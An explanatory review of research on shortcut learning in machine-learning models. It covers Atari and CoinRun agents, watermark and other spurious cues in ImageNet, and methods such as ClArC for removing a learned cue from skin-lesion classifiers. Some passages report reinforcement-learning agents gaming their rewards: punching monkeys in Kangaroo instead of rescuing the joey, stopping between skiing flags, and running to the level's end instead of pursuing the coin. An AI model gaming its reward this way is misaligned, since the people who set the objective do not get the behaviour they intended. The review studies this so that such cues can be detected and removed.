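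To correct the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained them. The new agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Because they never received the opponent's position, hiding the opponent did not change their input. The score in normal Pong is more informative, since it shows that an agent can play well without this cue.

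The researchers had earlier produced heatmaps for the convolutional agents, and these highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be playing sensibly. Delfosse and colleagues say this calls the faithfulness of such maps into question. But the maps did mark the opponent's paddle, and the agents did use it. The mistake was to assume that an agent that responds to all three objects uses each one as a person would. The decision tree revealed the problem because it included the relation between the paddles explicitly.

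The decision tree also exposed a loophole in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey. The agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys, which earned more points. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agent completed the level. Such corrections can create new loopholes. In a skiing game, the researchers tried a reward for staying close to the next pair of flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

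### Simplified Atari games

Because changing the opponent worked so well as a test, the same research group applied the idea to many other games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced software that alters Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. Blüml and colleagues used it mainly to make games easier. Added difficulty could explain why an agent does worse on a harder version of a game, but not why it does worse on an easier one.

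They trained or obtained agents for the original games and tested them without further training. This table shows some of the results, with the original game's score first. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game | Change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent freezes after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
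| Frostbite | Ice floes are aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields are three pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play from each result and computed the change as a share of the original:

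$$\text{change} = \frac{L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}}}{|L_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's lead over random play in the original game, and $L_{\text{new}}$ is its lead in the altered one. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions of Pong, the deep Q-network's lead shrinks from 39.7 to 5.7, a fall of about 86%. The lead fell by only about 10% for IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

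On 15 games with one change each, IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10, and the other convolutional agents did worse. SCoBots were more robust, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15. Agents that receive a list of objects coped well with new colours but still failed on most changes to the rules or movement.

For comparison, the researchers recruited at least eight people online for each game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Human performance rose in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

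The comparison probably overstates the gap between people and agents. The researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. People also had 15 minutes to learn the altered game, while the agents could not learn during the test. People played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice. A group that kept playing the original game would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Even so, practice does not explain why agents that scored thousands of points dropped almost to zero.

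The paper attributes the drops to shortcuts, but a lower score does not show which cue an agent was using. In Pong, the decision tree had already identified the cue. In Kangaroo, the result fits the earlier finding that agents earned their points by punching monkeys, since an agent that only does this has nothing to do once the monkeys are gone. In Breakout, the agents failed when the paddle and ball turned red, but they may have been unable to recognise objects in an unfamiliar shade, which is a different weakness from relying on a spurious correlation.

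The claim that agents rely on shortcuts "regardless of the algorithm" is also too strong. IMPALA's confidence intervals for the two versions of Pong overlap, and some agents did much better when the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still. IMPALA's larger network may have helped, but the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether the PPO agents had a similar one, so the effect of the network is hard to separate from that of the training algorithm.

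Other researchers have since used the altered games as a test. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 25 colour combinations of Breakout, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on altered versions of 13 games. *JAXtari* (2026) cites the failures on easier games as a reason for building a faster set of Atari-style games that researchers can edit.

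### What a CoinRun agent detects

An Atari game's levels are much the same every time it is played, so an agent can do well by memorising them, whereas CoinRun generates a new level each time. The player runs and jumps past enemies, lava and spinning buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun for about two billion steps and studied what its network detected.

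Their network also has an actor and a critic. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, so the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with later success counting for slightly less. To explain this output, the researchers combined two techniques in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found the clearest features.

They first used integrated gradients to divide the critic's output among the activations in this layer. If $a$ is the list of activations and $F$ is the rest of the network, the attribution is

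$$\left( \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a) \, d\alpha \right) \odot a$$

Suppose $F$ multiplies two activations with values 2 and 3, giving 6. Multiplying each activation by its gradient would assign 6 to both, or 12 in total. Averaging the gradients along the path from zero gives 1.5 and 1, so each activation gets 3, and the total matches the output of 6. Positive attribution means an activation raised the predicted chance of success.

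The layer has 32 channels, so the researchers next grouped them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as the sum of a few recurring patterns. They applied it to the attributions from a few thousand frames. This picks out channels that affect the prediction, whereas applying it to the activations would pick out any channel that responds strongly. They labelled each pattern by looking at the pieces of the game that activated it most. They could then colour each frame to show where the network detected a coin, a buzzsaw or an enemy, and whether this raised or lowered the prediction.

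To find errors, they searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. They found two misreadings of the screen:

- The predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network took a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.
- It fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network took the agent's own crouching figure, grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. There was also a real buzzsaw on the screen, but the attribution to the agent's figure was larger.

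Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. Nobody had suspected these cues before the explanations revealed them. But the researchers did not erase the yellow-brown shape or recolour the agent to confirm the cause.

### Editing the network

The researchers did test whether the features they had labelled were real. They took the direction $v$ that represented buzzsaws in the layer's activations and changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored this direction. To do this, they multiplied the weights by the matrix

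$$P = I - \frac{v v^T}{\|v\|^2}$$

which removes the part of any activation vector that points along $v$ and leaves the rest. In practice, $v$ consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit nearly amounted to switching that channel off. They made a second edit for enemies moving left, and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

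| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mostly caused the expected kind of failure. The second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are good evidence that the agent used the features as labelled. But buzzsaws and enemies are things the agent was supposed to notice, so the edits confirm the method but do not test the two misreadings.

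The last row shows that the explanation was incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than removing the feature, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Even with repeated edits, the researchers could remove only about half of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

The method also worked much less well on agents that had trained on few levels. An agent trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of them but only 62% of new ones. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects, and its predictions rose so smoothly that it seemed to have memorised how long each level took. On average, two researchers judged 20% of the features understandable in two such agents, and 84% in agents trained on 100,000 levels. These ratings were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5%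 of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. If the pattern is real, unintended cues are difficult to find this way, because the agents most likely to rely on them are also the hardest to explain.

Even the well-trained agent may not have been pursuing the coin. Delfosse and colleagues report that di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved it. The agents headed for the end of the level and avoided the coin. Attribution to the critic would not necessarily reveal this, because a visible coin is a good sign that the agent is about to succeed. It can therefore raise the critic's prediction even if the actor has only learned to run to the right. Hilton and colleagues noticed a related ambiguity, since every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If reaching the end should raise the prediction by 2 points, the network could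 add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same predictions until someone moved the coin away from the wall.

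## Watermarks and other recurring cues in ImageNet

ImageNet's training set has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 photographs each. Looking at every heatmap for five seconds would take about 1,800 hours. The original SpRAy reduces this work by grouping the heatmaps, but a person still has to compare eigenvalues across classes. That is practical for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC but not for 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues extended the method so that software could rank the classes first.

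### Ranking classes by how well their heatmaps separate

Anders and colleagues computed LRP heatmaps for a VGG16 network and linked similar ones, as in the original method. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links give each heatmap coordinates, which place heatmaps with many links between them close together. The extended method uses these coordinates to draw a two-dimensional map of each class, on which unusual groups lie far from the rest. It also uses them to calculate a score, $\tau$, for how well the groups separate.

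The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread within groups to the spread between them. If $x$ is the position of a heatmap, $\mu_k$ the mean of group $c_k$ and $\mu$ the mean of all the heatmaps, the two spreads are

$$S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{x \in c_k} (x - \mu_k)(x - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

The analysis finds the directions in which $S^{(b)}$ is largest relative to $S^{(w)}$. Suppose the heatmaps lie on a line, with one group at 1, 2 and 3 and another at 9, 10 and 11. The spread within the groups is 4 and the spread between them is 32, a ratio of 8. If the second group were at 3, 4 and 5, the ratio would be 0.5.

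Nobody knows beforehand how many groups a class contains, so the researchers repeated this for a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different clusterings and averaged the resulting scores $R$:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

A high $\tau$ means that the network bases its decisions on clearly different evidence for different images of the same class.

To check the ranking, the researchers judged by eye whether there was a likely artifact in each of the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 random ones. They then calculated the area under the curve (AUC) for each set. Here the AUC is the chance that a class with an artifact has a higher $\tau$ than a class without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was high among the top 20 classes but close to 0.5 in the other two sets, where artifacts appeared only occasionally.

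Anders and colleagues conclude that a high $\tau$ is an excellent indicator of an artifact and that a low $\tau$ does not guarantee its absence. The second conclusion is safe, but the first needs some caution because $\tau$ did no better than chance on the random classes, which were the fairest test of the ranking as a whole. With so few artifacts in that set, the result may be noisy. The people who judged the classes also relied on their own sense of what belongs to a "stole" or a "carton".

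### Watermarks, a laptop lid and bare torsos

The highest-ranked groups led the researchers to several cues:

| Class | Cue |
|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle of the picture, and an Alibaba watermark at the bottom right |
| Garbage truck | A watermark at the bottom left |
| Laptop | The same computer-generated laptop seen from behind, with different pictures on its lid |
| Mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
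| Stole | The heads of shop mannequins, and rounded picture corners |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The outlines of the pieces |
| Swimming trunks | Men's bare torsos |

The torsos were the hardest to find. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where relevance lies, which works for a border or a watermark in a fixed place. A torso can be anywhere in the image, so the researchers also ran SpRAy on the relevance of neurons in the network's inner layers, which respond to a feature wherever it appears. The laptop and mountain-bike classes separated best at the input, and the swimming trunks at an intermediate layer.

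They then split each class into 32 groups and left out one group at a time to see how far $\tau$ fell. For swimming trunks, the two groups that contributed most contained valid pictures of swimming trunks that happened to look alike, and the torsos came third. Software that flagged the most separable group would have removed valid examples and kept the cue. Separation shows that a group is unusual, so a person has to decide whether the reason is an artifact.

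Automating this decision also faces a more general obstacle. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a result by Lin and colleagues that two causal explanations can fit the same training data equally well but imply different answers about which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. Choosing between them requires information from outside the dataset, such as the fact that shops sell trunks without torsos.

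Anders and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 100 of the classes, pasted each cue into every validation image, and measured accuracy with and without it. The Chinese characters clearly lowered accuracy, and the mannequin heads lowered it less. The garbage-truck watermark had little effect, despite its high relevance in the heatmaps. The Alibaba watermark also had little effect. It appears in many classes and is so close to the image edge that random cropping may have removed it from most training images.

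The garbage-truck result does not show that the heatmaps were wrong, because the watermark could still add to the score of pictures that contain a truck. Removing the watermark from those pictures would test whether it adds to their score.

The jigsaw outlines had the largest effect, and accuracy collapsed when the researchers added them to other pictures. This was probably not an error, though. A photograph of a panda with puzzle-piece outlines across it looks like a jigsaw puzzle of a panda, and in many pictures in the jigsaw class, only the outlines identify the class.

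### The carton watermark in other models

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied the carton watermark in much more detail. They present it as a new discovery, though Anders and colleagues had described it two years earlier. The watermark's characters give the names of carton factories or their contacts, so it probably comes from sellers who mark their product photographs before posting them online.

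Unlike the horse tag, this cue is missing from the validation set, where none of the 50 carton pictures has the watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gets only 48% of those pictures right, compared with 76% over all classes. A low score on one class can have many causes, but here it was at least a hint that something was wrong.

Li and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark over the middle of every validation image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. Models responded to it even though its text differed from that in the training photographs, so Li and colleagues concluded that models respond to the presence of a watermark regardless of its content. However, *MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing such cues in transformers, suggests that a watermark's style, meaning and position all affect how much a model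 relies on it.

The table shows some of the results, with all changes in percentage points. ViT stands for vision transformer, a design that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and can label ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Main training data | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Change in accuracy | Change in average probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy on cartons |
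|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with altered textures | 60.1 | −17.3 | +4.91 | +52 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9 | −8.7 | +1.20 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14 (SWAG) | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 88.5 | −3.1 | +0.35 | +18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned web images (WIT) | 76.5 | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Captioned web images (LAION-2B) | 77.9 | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |
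| Reported average | | 78.6 | −10.7 | +1.74 | +26.7 |

The fall in accuracy overstates how much the models rely on the cue, because a watermark across the middle of a picture also covers part of the object. If ResNet-50 had lost 26.7 points mainly by mistaking other things for cartons, its average probability for "carton" should have risen by far more than 7.56 points. CLIP's average probability for "carton" barely changed, so nearly all of its lost accuracy must have another cause.

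Accuracy on the carton pictures is better evidence, because covering a carton with a watermark should make it harder to recognise, yet every model in the table recognised more of them. But there are only 50 of these pictures, so ResNet-50's gain of 40 points is 20 pictures, and the first CLIP model's gain of 12 points is 6. The average probability that this CLIP model gave to "carton" rose by only 1.75 points. It rose by 12 points for the CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, and Li and colleagues found carton pictures with watermarks in the LAION collections. The evidence that CLIP relies on the watermark is therefore reasonable for the LAION model but weak for the other.

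The second row illustrates the problem in the paper's title. This network was trained on images with altered textures to make it rely less on texture, but it gained more accuracy on watermarked cartons than the ordinary ResNet-50 did. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods and cues, where suppressing one cue increased a model's reliance on another. The evidence here is mixed, because this network's overall accuracy fell less than the ordinary network's.

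### How many classes contain a cue

The watermark is one cue in one class. Three papers went through ImageNet systematically, and their counts depend heavily on what they were counting.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for any feature that tends to accompany an object without being part of it, such as the fingers next to a plaster. They used a robust network, one trained to withstand small image changes designed to cause errors, because its neurons tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they took the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. Five online workers then looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly and voted on whether it responded to the object, a separate object or the background.

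The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be responding to something other than the object. The 160 were spread over 93 classes and included all five neurons for each of the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt.

To find out whether ordinary networks relied on the same things, Singla and Feizi added mild noise, instead of black patches, to the regions that each neuron responded to. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes in their test images. Noise on part of the surroundings, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on part of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, some feature of the surroundings mattered at least 20% more than some feature of the object. The trends were similar when the noise had similar total strength in each region, so the size of the regions probably does not explain the difference.

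*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the count to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged that 630 of 5,000 neurons responded to something other than the object, and 357 classes had at least one such neuron. A neuron that responded to mountains counted as a cue for "ski", "marmot" and "alpine ibex", but as part of the object for "valley" and "volcano".

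Many of these cues are useful context. For example, a flame is good evidence for a match even when its glare hides the matchstick. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore used a stricter condition, counting a cue only if it could produce the label without the object it names in the picture.

Their method starts from the same layer of a robust network. The score for a class is a sum of contributions from the neurons in that layer, and principal component analysis finds the combinations of contributions that vary most among the class's training images. This tends to pick out subgroups, such as the 15% of hummingbird photographs in which a bird feeder is clearly visible. For each combination, the method then alters a plain grey image to maximize that combination's contribution. If the result looks like a feeder with no bird, and the network still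 classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification.

One person spent about 45 seconds on each class, or 13 hours in total, and a second person checked the findings. They agreed on 322 cues in 233 classes. The cues included graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas, and jets of water for fireboats.

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed these cues with real photographs, which avoids the problems of editing images. They searched nine million pictures for ones that showed the cue but not the object, and found many that four different networks all labelled as that object. Some showed a bee on a bird feeder, which the networks labelled "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

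### Larger training sets and newer models

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set from such photographs, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 cues. Here, the AUC for the hummingbird class is the chance that a model gives a higher hummingbird probability to a picture of a real hummingbird than to a picture of a feeder without one. A model that ignores the cues would score 1.

| Model | ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned |
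|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of the dataset with separate categories for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a model pretrained on it has learned to distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. As with the photographs of faces, pretraining reduced the models' dependence on the cues but did not remove it, and flagpoles and bookshops remained strongly affected. Pretraining on billions of captioned pictures did no better, and a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B and then fine-tuned scored 0.912.

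These scores come from unusually difficult pictures. The researchers searched for images with as much of the cue as possible and kept only those that fooled at least two of four chosen networks. An AUC of 0.91 therefore does not mean a model makes this kind of mistake in 9% of everyday cases.

The studies also differ on which designs are most vulnerable. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi tested 42 models and found that transformers were more sensitive than convolutional networks to noise in an object's surroundings, but in the watermark test ResNet-50, a convolutional network, did much worse than the transformers. Resistance to one cue is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to others.

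All of these measurements are from 2022 or earlier, so they do not show how strongly the vision systems of 2026 respond to the same cues. More varied data and larger models reduced the effects in nearly every comparison, which is a reason to expect smaller effects now, but no model eliminated them. Recent work on remedies still treats the problem as open. *MiMu* says it is unknown how several cues interact in one model. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, developers now often use generative models to edit training images, for instance by changing the background or removing a watermark, but these edits cover only some of the cues in real data. The paper adds that there is still no theory of when suppressing one cue will strengthen another.

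### Müller's estimate that half of AI systems rely on such cues

People often quote a much broader claim about how common these cues are, made by Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University of Berlin, who worked on both the horse and ImageNet studies. His university, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Singapore University of Technology and Design issued a joint press release about the horse, pinball and Breakout results in March 2019. In the version on the Singapore university's website, *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?*, Müller calls it "quite conceivable that about half of the AI systems currently in use" rely on Clever Hans strategies, "implicitly or explicitly". The Fraunhofer HHI (2019) copy is dated 12 March. A version that the Bernstein Network (2019) published a day earlier has "as many as half", which reads more like an upper limit.

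In either wording, Müller was guessing. The study behind the release covered a few models for photographs and games, so it could not have produced a figure for all AI systems in use. Later retellings that present "half" as a finding are wrong.

The ImageNet studies allow a rough comparison, but the answer changes with the unit:

- Counted by model, half is too low. Every ImageNet classifier in Li and colleagues' main comparison gained accuracy on cartons when the watermark appeared, and every one that Neuhaus and colleagues list fell short of a perfect score.
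- Counted by class, the figure is 23% for cues that can produce a label on their own and 36% for anything outside the object. Both could be too low, because the researchers examined only five or ten features per class, and their methods cannot show cues that have no particular place in the picture.
- Counted by decision, nobody has a figure. It could be small, since a model that has learned the carton watermark will rarely meet one outside a seller's catalogue.

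Müller's remark was about systems in use, and ImageNet classifiers are a poor sample of those. Most of these classifiers learned from the same photographs, so finding the same watermark cue in a dozen classifiers is closer to one observation than to twelve. Many systems in use in 2019 did not process images at all. Estimating how many deployed systems rely on such cues would require a random sample of those systems, access to their training data, and agreement on how much a cue must affect a system's answers to count as reliance.

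## Coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs, and removing a learned cue

Researchers use ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in nine classes, to train networks that classify lesions. Some photographs show a coloured patch, which is a sticking plaster on the skin beside the lesion. Anders and colleagues report that these plasters appear only with melanocytic nevi, or moles, which are benign and form the largest class. A network that learns to associate plasters with moles would gain accuracy on these data, but it might call a melanoma harmless because there was a plaster next to it.

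Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on the ISIC dataset. It correctly classified 82.15% of the photographs in a held-out tenth of the data. Plasters in the photographs were already a known flaw in the dataset, so the researchers used heatmaps to check a suspicion. In three example photographs of moles, the network relied partly on the plasters. The researchers do not say how many of the mole photographs contain a plaster, so it is hard to judge how much a network could gain from the cue.

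Anders and colleagues tested the network's response to plasters by altering its internal activations, using a technique that later became the basis for several ways of removing a cue. The most direct intervention test would have been to paste a plaster beside a melanoma, or to edit one out of a picture of a mole, but plasters vary in shape and position, so no single patch of pixels represents them all.

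### Concept activation vectors

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of activations, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a direction in that space that represents something people can name, such as stripes or plasters. Finding one takes three steps:

1. Collect some images that contain the concept and some that do not.
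2. Run them all through the network up to the chosen layer and record the activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the vector $v$.

When the concept is an unintended cue, both sets of images should come from the same class. If one set had shown moles with plasters and the other melanomas without them, $v$ would also have captured the difference between moles and melanomas.

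The vector can measure how sensitive the network is to the concept. If $f(a)$ is the network's score for a class, given the activations $a$, the sensitivity is

$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

With a gradient of $(3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the sensitivity is 3, so a small step in the concept's direction raises the score by three times the step's length.

A classifier's weights can be a poor guide to this direction. Suppose that a plaster raises the first of two activations by 1, and that the lighting adds the same random amount to both. The best way to detect a plaster is to subtract the second activation from the first, which gives weights in the direction $(1, -1)$. But the plaster itself moves the activations only in the direction $(1, 0)$. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe an alternative by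 Pahde and colleagues that avoids this problem. It calculates how each activation varies with a label $q$, which is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the rest:

$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(a, q)}{\text{var}(q)}$$

In the example, this gives $(1, 0)$, because the lighting is unrelated to the plasters. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, this version usually worked better than the classifier's weights.

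### Adding the plaster direction to the activations

Anders and colleagues computed a CAV for the plasters from the mole photographs and added it to the activations of the photographs in their training set. At layer 10 of the network, the average probability of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and the average probability of the right class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. The network therefore uses whatever the CAV represents as strong evidence for a mole.

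The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because these averages cannot all cover the same photographs. About half of the photographs show moles, so if "mole" had an average probability of 0.94 over the whole set, the right class would average at least 0.45. The figure of 0.11 makes sense if it leaves out the moles. But for layer 4 the paper gives 0.94 for "mole" and 0.30 for the right class, and 0.30 is too low if both averages include the moles and too high if both leave them out.

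To check that the direction represented plasters, the researchers computed LRP heatmaps for the linear classifier. At layer 10, the relevance was precisely on the plasters. At layer 4, it was more diffuse, and in one example some of it was on the mole. At the input layer, adding the direction lowered the average probability of "mole" to 0.00, so the direction did not represent the cue there.

### Deleting images, editing them and penalising relevance

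The simplest remedy is to delete every photograph with a plaster and retrain the network. Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards everything else the network could have learned from those photographs, which matters when data are scarce. Retraining a large network can also take a lot of computation.

Someone also has to find the affected images before deleting them. One method for detecting tampered training data looks for images with unusual internal activations. Anders and colleagues tested it on small photographs, some of which they had marked with a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels. When they put the patch on pictures of other things and mislabelled them as aeroplanes, the method separated the tampered images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. When they put it on a quarter of the real aeroplanes, the AUC was barely above 0.5. The network still processes an aeroplane with a patch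 much like any other aeroplane, and the same is true of a mole with a plaster beside other moles.

Editing a cue out of an image keeps the rest of the content, but it cannot recover what an opaque plaster or watermark covers. In one approach, a person looks at explanations of the model's decisions during training and marks the parts of the images that should not affect them. The software then adds copies of those images to the training data, with the marked parts replaced by noise or another pattern.

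Other researchers leave the images alone and change what the network is trained to do. Normally, training minimises a loss that measures classification errors. These methods add a second term that penalises unwanted explanations:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In "Right for the Right Reasons", Ross and colleagues penalise high relevance in regions a person has marked as irrelevant, such as the skin around a mole. CDEP, a similar method by Rieger and colleagues, measures relevance with an explanation method called contextual decomposition.

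Marking regions works for a plaster beside a lesion, but not for a cue such as a colour cast, which also covers the lesion. Anders and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a network can be manipulated to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. A low penalty therefore does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the cue.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises the network's squared sensitivity to a CAV. This requires a person to identify which images contain the cue, but not to mark where it is. With the gradient $(3, 1)$ from the example above, the penalty is 9. If training changes the gradient to $(0, 1)$, the penalty is 0, and the network can still use the second activation. The penalty can also apply to only some classes.

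### Class artifact compensation

RR-ClArC is a later version of class artifact compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced in two forms. Projective ClArC removes the cue from the network's activations, and augmentative ClArC spreads it over all the classes and retrains the network.

The projective form inserts an extra step after one layer of the network. If $x$ is the list of activations at that layer, the step replaces it with

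$$h(x) = (I - vv^T)x + vv^T z$$

Here $v$ is the CAV and $z$ is the average of the activations for images without the cue. The first term removes the part of $x$ that lies along $v$, and the second replaces it with the corresponding part of $z$. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$, $x = (4, 2)$ and $z = (1, 3)$, the first term gives $(0, 2)$ and the second gives $(1, 0)$, so the result is $(1, 2)$. The plaster had raised the first activation to 4, and the projection resets it to 1, the average for photographs without a plaster, while leaving the second activation unchanged.

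This takes no retraining, but it relies on the strong assumption that nothing useful lies along $v$. Suppose two photographs without plasters have activations $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the difference between them helps distinguish a mole from a melanoma. The projection turns both into $(1, 2)$, so the later layers receive the same input for both. The projection also removes a feature for every class, although Delzer and Bender note that the same feature can be an unintended cue for one class and a legitimate sign of another.

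Augmentative ClArC adds the cue to images from every class, so that it no longer helps to distinguish between the classes. For simple cues, the researchers paste the cue into the images. For more complex ones, they can use the same formula but set $z$ to the average for images *with* the cue. If that average is $(5, 3)$, a clean photograph at $(1, 2)$ moves to $(5, 2)$. They then continue training the later layers but keep the earlier ones fixed, because changing the earlier layers could shift the cue's direction.

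Augmentative ClArC lets the network learn other features to replace the cue. Anders and colleagues say that projective ClArC cannot improve how well a network generalises, because it leaves the weights unchanged. They see its main use as giving a fairer estimate of how well a network performs without the cue.

### Results on ISIC, ImageNet and Adience

On ISIC, Anders and colleagues added the plaster direction to the activations and then applied the projection. At layers 4 and 10, the average probability returned to 0.96 for the right class and 0.52 for "mole", both within 0.01 of their original values.

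This recovery is only limited evidence that $v$ represents plasters. The projection sets the part of the activations along $v$ to a fixed value, so it cancels any shift along $v$, whatever $v$ represents. In the example above, $(14, 2)$ also becomes $(1, 2)$. At the input layer, the direction did not represent plasters, yet the projection still raised the probability of the right class from 0.38 to 0.83.

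Anders and colleagues recognised this limitation and also compared heatmaps for three unaltered photographs of moles with plasters. After the projection at layer 10, the plasters had much less relevance and the moles had more. At layer 4, the moles often lost relevance too. This is better evidence because the plasters are real, but it covers only three photographs. The researchers did not report how the corrected network's accuracy changed on ISIC, or whether it handled a melanoma with a plaster correctly.

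They had more direct evidence for augmentative ClArC on ImageNet, where they had pasted cues such as the jigsaw outlines into every validation image. They repeated this test with networks fine-tuned with a cue spread over all 100 classes. Accuracy recovered to about 50% with the jigsaw outlines. It also improved clearly with the Chinese characters on cartons and slightly with the mannequin heads, but little with the other cues, which had barely lowered it. Accuracy on the original images did not visibly fall for any of the cues.

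Projective ClArC also had little effect on clean ImageNet photographs, changing the network's average scores by no more than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one test, when the researchers added the mannequin-head direction at layer 4, the average score for the right class fell from 0.91 to 0.48 and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The projection brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11, but this test is circular in the same way as the one on ISIC.

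The choice of layer made a large difference. As when finding cues, early layers worked best for removing simple ones such as the laptop lid, and later layers for varied ones such as the bare torsos. The examples used to compute the CAV also mattered. All the pictures of stoles with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the CAV represented the stole as well as the corners. At layer 10, the projection mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, while the relevance of the corners rose.

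The same kind of mixing occurred with the shirt collars and uncovered ears on Adience. After the researchers added the collar direction at layer 10, the projection lowered the average probability of "male" from 0.94 to 0.40, well below the original 0.51, so it removed more than they had added. The network may have relied heavily on collars, or the projection may also have removed legitimate features of men's faces.

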